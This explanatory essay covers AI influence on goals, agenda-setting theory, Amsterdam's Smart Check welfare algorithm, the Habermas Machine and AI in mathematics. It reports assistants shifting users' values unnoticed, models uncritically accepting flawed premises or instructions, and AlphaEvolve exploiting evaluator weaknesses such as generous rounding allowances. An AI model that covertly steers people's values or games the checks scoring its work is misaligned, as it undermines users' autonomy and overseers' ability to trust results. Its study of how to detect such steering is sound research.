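An assistant can influence what people value even when it is instructed not to recommend anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise three people with real dilemmas, taken from Reddit posts. One was considering a better-paid job in another city. Another, aged 18, wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third wanted to move out of a household that relied on him for rent and care of a younger sibling. After writing their advice on each dilemma, participants answered 19 questions about their own values.

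The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. For the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the output of the same three models.

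The main measure was how much weight participants gave to personal interests, such as achievement and independence, compared with their relations to others, such as tradition and care. Compared with the fixed text, conversation moved participants towards personal interests by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. These are small to medium effects (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, based on the standard deviation of the starting scores). By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, none statistically significant.

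Most of the shift came from *self-enhancement*, which covers values such as achievement and power. Participants' unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly changed. They reused words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but the advice didn't become more alike across participants. Their opinions of the assistant didn't predict how far their values moved.

The cause is uncertain. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from extra time to think. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a live model could raise others. No group discussed the dilemma with another person, and such a discussion might have had the same effect. The researchers didn't score which way the advice leaned, so the shift may not have changed anybody's recommendation.

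The return to normal fits either view of objectives. A conversation may create priorities that last only as long as the task, or it may briefly draw attention to one part of a stable set of values, much as hunger leads people to buy more food. Even a brief shift could matter if someone signs a tenancy agreement during it.

### Telling help from steering

An assistant that helps someone form a goal will almost always influence them, since even a neutral question draws attention to something. Fourati and colleagues say influence becomes manipulation when it undermines a person's ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect it. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to remain coherent, rest on sound beliefs and be ones they endorse on reflection.

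These are sensible standards, but the experiment on values shows how hard they are to apply. Participants were free to argue with the assistant, but people can't contest a shift they haven't noticed. Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with their new goal is not enough either, because they will probably approve if the conversation changed the standard by which they judge goals. Comparisons between people, or between occasions, are more informative.

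| Test | Procedure | Possible sign of steering | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different routes | Show similar people the same proposals in different orders | Their final goals depend heavily on the order | People with no firm view may drift anyway |
| Delay | Ask again a week later, without the assistant | The goal has faded | Successful manipulation can last too |
| Disclosure | Explain how the system chose its suggestions and who paid for it | People abandon the goal | People may defend a goal they have already acted on |
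| Changed interests | Vary at random which result benefits the system's owner | People's goals follow the owner's interests | A bias that benefits nobody would escape notice |

Fourati and colleagues suggest comparing people who take different routes, but they point out that ordinary changes of mind can produce similar results. The delay test needs particular care because persistence is poor evidence that a goal is the person's own. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot set up to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. Salvi and colleagues in effect used the last test in their e-book experiment by sponsoring books at random, and they detected strong steering by assistants told to persuade.

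Fourati and colleagues also warn of *target collapse*, in which an assistant narrows people's goals too early to the few it happens to suggest. They want systems to preserve abandoned alternatives and let users return to them. For example, an image generator could keep images of both the modern coffee shop and the café so that the user can still change their mind.

### Putting premises where people can dispute them

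A more formal safeguard is to keep a written list of the premises behind a decision. Jain proposes a system that stores three kinds of premise: goals, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards of evidence. Each premise has a status of draft, contested, committed or rejected. The system blocks a consequential action until every premise it depends on is committed, unless the expert in charge overrides the block and the system records the risk.

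How people respond to new information depends on the type of premise it challenges. If it conflicts with a goal, they reconsider the goal. If it conflicts with a causal belief, they investigate, and if it casts doubt on a standard of evidence, they negotiate a new one. In Jain's example of the physics teacher, the plan to move the student on depends on the premise that a high drill score shows understanding. The assistant marks this premise as contested and proposes a short check, in which the student explains the law and solves an unfamiliar problem. The student fails, so the teacher explains the idea again before moving on.

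Checking everything would exhaust people, so Jain wants the assistant to raise a doubt only when the answer could change the decision and is worth the interruption. This rule has the same weakness as the one for deciding whom to consult. The system also can't display a premise that neither the expert nor the assistant has thought of.

Jain predicts that teams using such a system would commit to decisions faster without worse results, rely on AI more appropriately and reopen fewer old arguments. No experiment has yet tested this. The system may also hinder target emergence, because people may be reluctant to revise a goal once it is marked "committed". The label would suit the designer, who was still exploring, less well than the physics teacher, who knew from the start that the student should understand the law.

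### Whether models question a request

Any such system depends on the assistant noticing doubtful premises, and current models often don't. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on turning ordinary questions into database queries, using 1,800 sound questions and a flawed version of each. In one flawed version, a user asks about the "person with id 5", but nothing in the database shows which kind of person this means. A model may assume, without saying so, that the user means an actor and return a query that runs without error.

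The researchers varied what they told the models about possible flaws. The table gives averages across all 16.

| What the model was told | Flaws it noticed | Sound questions it wrote a query for | Sound questions it judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flaws | 32% | 99% | Not asked |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% | 83% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% | 32% |

Without a warning, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed only 49 per cent of the flaws. When told that a flaw existed, the models reported one in almost every question, including most of the sound ones. They accepted the instruction as uncritically as they had accepted the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided this when given a milder warning, noticing 71 per cent of flaws and judging 99 per cent of sound questions valid. Newer models also noticed more flaws without a warning. The rate rose from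 26 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 42 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49 per cent for Opus 5.5.

With the milder warning, the models detected more than 90 per cent of contradictions but only 24 per cent of ambiguous questions and 19 per cent of those with unclear intent. Database questions are far simpler than policy decisions, but the two low rates are more worrying because a badly framed policy problem is probably more often unclear than self-contradictory.

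Tests of other tasks had similar results. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations and found that they detected about 52 per cent of flawed premises on average. Once they detected a flaw, most could locate it and respond sensibly. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. These did worse, making no criticism in about two-thirds of the flawed cases, though newer models have replaced many of them.

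*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on decisions closer to a manager's. One plan, for a product meant to relieve global loneliness, defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Three models accepted the target without comment, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged it. Two of the four challenged an order to move half of a firm's customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles. The study used a single scenario for each kind of flaw, so the results are weak evidence of how often models challenge such goals. A goal can also look absurd to a model that lacks context. A target of 100 users might be sensible for a cautious trial, so the model should ask about the goal before objecting to it.

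Clarifying questions helped in the main experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated questions about 30 ambiguous business tasks, and three management experts answered them. When Gemini then advised on the clarified tasks, its average score for respecting the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5. Some of this gain is almost automatic, because clear constraints are easier to follow and to score against. But the advice scored about the same for practicality with or without the answers, so a manager couldn't have told from how practical a plan seemed whether anyone had clarified the goal.

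The request for a cheaper holiday would pass all these checks, because it contains no contradiction and is clear enough to act on. Asking more questions won't always help either. In the shopping test, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, and many of the simulated customers' preferences came out only through examples or explanations. The parents might also have found it easier to react to an example, such as two weeks at home listed beside the six holidays.

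## How problems get onto the agenda, or are kept off it

The parents could have brought up the Saturday shift at any time, but for a public problem, somebody has to persuade a body with the power to act and very little time to consider it. The *agenda* is the set of problems that officials are seriously considering, and most of what troubles people never gets onto it. By the time a city asks a computer to generate options, the problem is usually already on the agenda.

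### Who joins the argument

A proposer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer has power over the answer to a question, but the American political scientist Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, was more interested in who picks the question. He wrote that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." A modern society has billions of potential conflicts, he said, and only a few become significant. Every way of organising politics favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the *mobilization of bias*. One of the surest ways to suppress a conflict is to give people nowhere to pursue it. People across a large urban area may hate the traffic, for example, but have no single government to complain to.

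Schattschneider used the *scope* of a conflict to mean how many people, and which people, get involved. Suppose a tenant complains about damp and the landlord does nothing. If forty other tenants and the local newspaper take up the complaint, the landlord may have to give way. The weaker side therefore usually wants to widen a conflict, while the stronger side wants to keep it private. The tenant can also lose because people are preoccupied with something bigger, such as the impending closure of the town's only factory. Schattschneider thought these bigger, unrelated conflicts were a greater danger to a cause than its opponents.

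### Grievances that go no further

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called the suppression of conflicts *nondecision-making*. It happens when a community's values, rules and power relations effectively prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. A council that debates and rejects a proposal has made a decision, whereas a *non-decision* leaves no record in the minutes.

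Their example comes from a study of Springdale, a pseudonym for a small American town. The school administrators had serious complaints, but they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and mostly weren't professionals, and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. So the administrators kept quiet, and nobody had to overrule them.

The British political theorist Steven Lukes thought even this account too narrow, because it still starts from people who know they have a grievance. In a 1974 book he distinguished three dimensions of power: winning open disputes, keeping issues off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that no dispute arises. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes his view that preventing conflict in this third way is the most effective and most insidious use of power. The people who lose by it may not be aware of their own interests. This makes the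 idea important if true, but very hard to check, since an observer who claims to know what other people really want could be wrong.

### Problems that nobody blocks

Problems can also fail to reach the agenda without anyone benefiting. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations, especially universities, where goals are vague, members don't fully understand how the place works, and people drift in and out of meetings. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing arrive more or less independently. Staff may argue about pay in a meeting about a car park because that is the meeting they are at. Solutions also have supporters, who look for somewhere to use them. Cohen and colleagues call a computer "an answer actively looking for a question", rather than just something an organisation discovers when it has trouble with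 its payroll.

They built a simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and 20 problems, and ran it in 324 versions that varied the workload and who could take part in what. After 20 rounds the organisation had made nine of its ten choices on average, but 12.3 of the 20 problems were still unsolved, although nobody was trying to obstruct anything. It made many of the choices before any problem was attached to them, or after the problems had moved to another choice. Even under the lightest load, when the members had three times the energy needed to solve everything, only 55 per cent of choices solved a problem.

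John Kingdon, an American political scientist, adapted the idea to national government in a 1984 book based on 247 interviews in Washington. He described three streams. In the problem stream, statistics, disasters and complaints lead people to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years. An extract in University of Utah's *Garbage Can* describes a community of such specialists and their "policy primeval soup". The politics stream includes elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A problem gets onto the agenda when somebody joins the three streams during a brief *policy window*. For example, after a train crash, an engineer who has wanted automatic brakes for ten years can offer them to a minister who needs to announce a response quickly.

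### Whether anyone can observe a non-decision

In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) sharply criticized the concept of non-decisions. He pointed out that no scholar had done field research explicitly on them, including the two who had invented the term. He thought that much of the necessary data was unobtainable and that the rest wouldn't show who held power. By 1970 the definition had also expanded to cover any decision that thwarted a challenge to the decision-maker's interests, so officials would seem to make a non-decision every time they won. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that the concept conflates covert control by particular people with a bias built into how a place works.

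Bachrach and Baratz anticipated part of this. They admitted that a non-decision is invisible, but held that an observer can find both the grievance and the rules and habits that keep it off the agenda. The Springdale case supports their view, because the researchers there did learn what the administrators were keeping quiet about.

A grievance gives researchers something to observe, but it doesn't prove that power kept the grievance quiet. In the garbage-can simulation, most problems went unsolved even though no one was blocking them. An investigator therefore needs a comparison, and Matthew Crenson published one in the same year as Wolfinger's attack. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had filthy air, but East Chicago passed a law against it in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. The company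 had hardly needed to say anything, because people in Gary guessed how it might react.

The comparison is good evidence but not conclusive. People in Gary may have known what they were breathing and decided they would rather keep their jobs. Powerful people sometimes keep quiet too. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most leading businessmen favoured a law to weaken unions but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed.

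The table sets out what an investigator might look for under each account.

| Account | Evidence that something kept a problem off the agenda | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of conflict | People looked for allies or a forum, and opponents or rules stopped them | A bigger conflict took everyone's attention |
| Non-decisions | People had a grievance and kept quiet because of the reaction they expected; it became an issue in a similar place | They thought it too minor to raise |
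| Lukes's third dimension | Complaints begin once people have better information, or stop depending on whoever benefits from their silence | They already knew the facts and accepted the trade-off |
| Kingdon's streams | The problem and a workable proposal were both well known, and officials let several good moments pass | No good moment came |
| Garbage can | The problem moves to another meeting whenever a decision is near, and the same people gain each time | Overwork and chance |

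### Amsterdam's welfare check

When people apply for welfare in Amsterdam, caseworkers pick out doubtful applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and applicants may get their money late. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in more of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

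Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The city's designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and past benefits. The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations, so the target variable was whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that staff had applied that label subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

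The designers also had to decide what fairness meant. The table gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
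| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share has nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last measure and all other applicants on the other three. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The first model failed by that standard. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, an unusual step, and found that they had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals. The team then changed the weights on the training cases until the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost gone, but the gap between full-time parents and other people widened.

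In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. (*Researchworthiness*, in the city's Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.) Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the right ones. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the excess flags by raising the cut-off score, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because the two accounts differ on whether anyone screened the same applications by hand during the pilot.

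The project's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later explained that he could hardly have defended a pilot that showed such bias. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

### The council that rejected the aim

Amsterdam had an advisory Participation Council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates for them. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021, and its comments led the city to cut the number of variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the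 pilot's 1,600 applicants would have committed fraud.

The city went ahead. Its elected councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, four years into the work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. In Schattschneider's terms, the scope of the conflict had stayed very small.

Carol Bacchi, a political scientist in Australia, has a method for finding what a project like Smart Check takes for granted. She starts with what a policy proposes to do, works back to the problem this implies, and asks six questions. The answers here are one possible reading of Smart Check.

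| Bacchi's question | Smart Check |
|---|---|
| What does the policy represent the problem to be? | The city investigates the wrong applicants |
| What does this assume? | Past investigations are a guide to future errors, and the benefit rules themselves are sound |
| How did this view come about? | Through decades of fraud enforcement, then scandals over biased algorithms |
| What does it leave unexamined? | Benefits that lag behind prices, heavy paperwork, people who never claim |
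| What effects does it have? | Every applicant becomes a risk to score, and most of the effort goes into testing for bias |
| Who defends it, and how could others challenge it? | City staff and consultants defend it; recipients, councillors and journalists can challenge it |

Bacchi also asks analysts to apply the same questions to their own account of the problem. Her method can show that a policy leaves out an issue, but every policy leaves out nearly all issues. To show that somebody kept a problem off the agenda, an analyst would need evidence that people raised it and evidence of what happened next.

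The recipients' representatives wanted Amsterdam to deal with the cost of living, recipients' duty to document every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of them. Their demand to stop Smart Check isn't a non-decision in the original sense, because officials heard it and decided to carry on. The other complaints are more likely to be non-decisions. However, a city spokesperson said that Amsterdam had changed its policies to show more trust, and that national law obliges municipalities to punish people. If the law does require this, the conflict belonged in the national parliament, where a city's advisory council has no seat.

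The city's later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam) credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm but omits its call to abandon the experiment. In January 2024 the city abolished the council. According to the decree (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, and a new one would follow. The decree doesn't mention Smart Check or link the abolition to the dispute.

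Smart Check's manager thought the council was too emotional ever to have approved it. The council's members were not a random sample of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, but surveys elsewhere suggest that their distrust is common. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by an official and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to accept the AI. The others overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who don't live on benefits may make the same mistake, which is a good reason to ask recipients before deciding on the aim.

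### Whether the tool came first

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said, "We are being seduced by technological solutions for the wrong problems." He asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. On his account, Smart Check was like the computer in the garbage can model, a solution that was available before anyone had chosen a problem for it.

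Amsterdam's officials were worried about doubtful applications well before anyone offered them machine learning. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, and it had used a crude scorecard for fraud long before Smart Check. This history counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which the availability of AI puts the problem on the agenda.

A weaker claim, that the tool favoured one form of an old problem over the others, is more plausible. The city had thousands of past investigations to train a model on, but a welfare office is unlikely to have equally good records on people who never contacted it. Similarly, at CarCorp, a manager wanted to use data science from the outset, and the definition of a good lead then shifted towards what the data could support. But these are two cases, chosen because they were interesting, and neither shows what the organisation would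 have worked on without the tool.

The garbage-can simulation can't settle the matter either. Cohen and colleagues describe solutions in search of problems, but to keep the program simple, they didn't match particular solutions to particular problems. For the same reason, they used a single number, 0.6, for how much of people's effort went into solving anything. Their claim about computers rests on what they observed in real organisations, mostly universities. A proper test would give a tool to some departments before others and record which problems each department listed before and after. If departments with a fraud model listed more fraud problems afterwards while the amount of fraud stayed level, the tool would have changed the agenda.

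That wouldn't always be a bad thing. Cohen and colleagues think that organisations often don't know what the question is until they have an answer. Smart Check led Amsterdam to measure the bias of its own caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory, but now there were figures. When the pilot ended, the city went back to that process. The Pulitzer Center found that the city had promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions and postponed it several times. This may be the best candidate for a non-decision in this case, since the problem is documented and no one has had to vote against dealing with it. But the staff responsible for the report may simply be too busy to write it. The city's internal correspondence could show which explanation is right.

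### Agreeing on a question somebody else chose

Amsterdam's recipients could criticize the aim but couldn't change it. In an experiment with AI mediation, people had considerable influence over the answer to a question but no say in choosing the question. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a language model trained to write statements that a divided group could endorse. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through free discussion. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the research.

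In a typical session, five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system generated many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the ones likely to rank highest. The members ranked these and criticised the winner. The system then wrote revised versions, and the members chose again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, a modest margin given that the mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, with no such rise when people only read one another's opinions. The revised statements also gave some extra weight to dissenters' criticisms. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, selected to resemble the British population, had similar results.

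This is a form of generate-and-select that gives the selectors a fairly large role, because the options start from what they wrote and they can send the options back. But the researchers set the questions. If Amsterdam had put "How can Smart Check treat applicants fairly?" to a mixed group of officials and recipients, the group might well have agreed on fewer variables and no use of age, which are the changes the city made anyway. The members of the Participation Council could have written that there should be no Smart Check, and a statement to that effect might even have won, but the officials in the group would have had strong reason to rank it last.

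The same method could help with the earlier step of choosing a question if the group first proposed questions and then ranked them. Recipients might have proposed a question about the paperwork, and officials one about the fraud. The experiment didn't include this step, so it doesn't show whether people who can agree on an answer to someone else's question could also agree on which question to ask.

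## Deciding which research problems are worth solving

The groups that used the Habermas Machine answered questions that researchers had chosen for them. Researchers mostly choose their own questions, and a bad choice can waste years of their work. To choose well, they have to judge a problem's *worth*, meaning how much people would gain if somebody solved it. Worth is easy to confuse with difficulty or fame.

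Counting the pebbles on Brighton beach would be very difficult, but nobody needs the number. Some valuable results, however, are easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". The proof takes a few pages once the preliminaries are right.

A problem can become famous because a child can understand it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube, and that the same holds for all higher powers. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to prove it when he was about 11, as he recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He failed, but he noticed that the gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, that the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and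 that the next gaps are all 6. When a teacher later covered such sequences, Gowers understood them much better because he had found them himself. He would have gained none of this by reading somebody else's proof.

### Significance and well-ordered science

In his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked what makes a scientific question significant. He argued that there are endlessly many truths and most aren't worth knowing, so he rejected the view that science aims at the complete truth about the world and that a question matters if it contributes to that aim. He compared science to mapmaking. No map is ideal for every purpose, because a walker needs footpaths and a train passenger needs stations.

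On his account, a question is significant because of its links to things people care about, whether for practical reasons or out of curiosity. A biologist may study one protein in fruit-fly embryos because it helps explain how embryos develop in general. That matters to doctors and to anyone curious about how an egg becomes an animal. If people's interests change, or a link turns out not to hold, the protein may stop being significant.

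This raises the question of whose interests count. Kitcher's answer was an ideal he called *well-ordered science*, in which the research agenda is the one that an imaginary group of representatives would choose as follows:

1. The representatives start with what people like them want from research.
2. They learn from experts what research has found and where it might lead, listen to one another's needs, and revise their wishes.
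3. They agree on a list of outcomes and how much each matters, or vote if they can't agree.
4. Experts estimate each project's chance of producing those outcomes.
5. The representatives choose a budget and a set of projects, within moral limits on how scientists may carry them out.

Science is well ordered if its agenda matches the one the meeting would have produced, even if the meeting never takes place. Kitcher contrasted this with *vulgar democracy*, in which people's uninformed wishes set the agenda. In 2004 he and James Flory applied the ideal to medical research. By a well-known estimate, less than 10 per cent of research money in medicine went to diseases that caused 90 per cent of the world's ill health.

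The meeting is imaginary, so nobody can check what the representatives would decide. One person can insist that they would fund a particle accelerator and another that they would fund malaria vaccines. Critics such as the political theorist Mark Brown have also wanted more attention to real institutions, where people can object. The ideal is still useful for spotting gross failures. It is hard to imagine informed representatives of the whole world choosing the split of medical spending that Kitcher and Flory criticized, even if they disagreed about accelerators.

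The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a different objection to planning in 1962. He imagined people working together on a giant jigsaw puzzle. They do best if each watches where the others place pieces and looks for the next piece that might fit, because a single director couldn't keep track of so many openings. Forecasts of usefulness can also be badly wrong. The mathematician G. H. Hardy cited number theory as useless in 1940, and it now protects online payments. These are good reasons to let scientists choose their own projects. But somebody still has to divide money between fields such as medicine and physics, and Kitcher's question still applies to that decision.

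### A rule for priorities, worked through

The fourth and fifth steps amount to a calculation. In its simplest form, a problem's priority is

chance of success × value of a solution − cost of the attempt.

Suppose a research institute is considering two problems, X and Y. Solving X would be worth 100 units, and solving Y would be worth 10. The last row shows Y after machines have become good at solving problems whose answers they can check.

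| Problem | Value | Chance of success | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 5% | 4 | 1 |
| Y, before machines | 10 | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Y, with machines | 10 | 90% | 1 | 8 |

The two problems start with equal priority. Machines then raise Y's priority to 8, so the institute moves its effort to Y, although nobody's values have changed and solving X would still be worth ten times as much. X would need a 12 per cent chance of success to match Y's priority. A fixed budget favours Y even more. Twelve units of money would pay for three problems like X, with a total priority of 3, or 12 problems like Y, with a total of 96.

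If the numbers are right, the institute should move from X to Y. Useful answers that take little effort are worth having, and the institute can go back to X when it runs out of problems like Y. The mathematician Thomas Bloom hoped for something like this when he built a website for the problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he thought modern techniques could clear up the more obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". The programmer Simon Willison quotes a gloomier view, that people are mining the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

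The rule also leaves out what people learn from an attempt. Suppose a mathematician who works on Y learns something worth 8, whether or not the attempt succeeds. That raises the priority of the human attempt from 1 to 9, above the machine's 8. If the lesson is worth only 3, the human attempt's priority is 4, and the problem should go to the machine. Much of the dispute about AI in mathematics is over how much this learning is worth.

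Real figures for the other terms are becoming available. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9 per cent. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of all the problems it was given. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this at $100 to $1,000.

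The cost of a result should include the cost of failed attempts. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many attempts failed. If failed attempts in October cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about 11 times the quoted price, or between $1,000 and $11,000. That is still far less than the cost of employing a mathematician for a year.

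At those prices, the scarce resource is the time of people who can understand the results. If an expert needed two weeks to digest each of the 722 papers, getting through them all would take about 28 years. Mathematicians therefore still have to decide which problems are worth their attention, but they may now do so after the machine has solved them.

### How a search with an evaluator works

Machines have reduced the effort of solving problems most where a program can check the answers. One example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Nature* in 2023. One problem it worked on resembles the card game Set, in which each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for certain triples. The largest collection of cards with no such triple has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features. With eight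 features there are 6,561 possible cards, and the largest collection known before FunSearch had 496.

FunSearch approached the problem like this:

1. A person writes an *evaluator*, a program that scores any proposed answer, and a simple starting program with a part left open for improvement.
2. The system shows a language model a few of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new version.
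3. The evaluator runs the new program, throws it away if its answer breaks the rules, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. The system goes back to step 2, and may repeat the cycle millions of times.

It found a collection of 512. The search could succeed even if the language model was wrong nearly every time, because the evaluator detected the failures with very little compute.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on whole programs instead of one small part and can use several scores at once. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres. Other developers have since released similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

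In all of these, the person who poses the problem normally writes the evaluator, and so sets the objective. A mistake in the evaluator can make a bad solution score well. When Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, they found that it would exploit weaknesses in an evaluator, such as too generous an allowance for rounding errors. They could fix these weaknesses because they knew what a real solution would look like. An evaluator for a city's bus timetable might have a similar weakness that nobody recognises.

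The need for an evaluator also affects which problems people submit. The research group Epoch AI has collected unsolved problems designed so that a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution, and it sells access to these programs. One problem asks for a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had found such a grid when Epoch posed the problem, but a computer can check one by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. No program can score an explanation of why prime numbers look so random. In the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026), Tao says he wants mathematicians to be more aware of all their broader goals, including those that computers can't efficiently resolve.

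Proof checkers such as Lean greatly widen the range of problems that can be checked automatically. Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language, without a new evaluator for each problem. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Somebody still has to write the statement, however. Erdős posed some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anybody could say whether a machine had solved it. Lean also doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving, and it will accept a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis.

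### The dispute over famous problems

In September 2026, soon after AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but think that the companies' push to do so as a benchmark is harming mathematics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

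1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new understanding, because people could hardly do it without new ideas.
3. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook.
4. AI can produce the solution without the understanding, and faster than people can absorb it.
5. So solved problems are no longer a good measure of progress, and chasing them may "destroy fertile ground".

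In other words, a solved problem was a proxy. The medallists add that supervisors often pick problems to develop their students' skills, and that hurried announcements leave no time to credit earlier work. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) had already reported a fear among mathematicians that industry publicity misrepresents what their subject is for.

The economist Joshua Gans notes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that mathematicians themselves decided the seven problems deserved more attention and offered a million dollars for solving each. This is a fair point against anyone who blames the companies for choosing the wrong problems. It is weaker against the medallists' actual argument, because the prizes were set up when only people could win them, and a person who won one would have had to understand something new.

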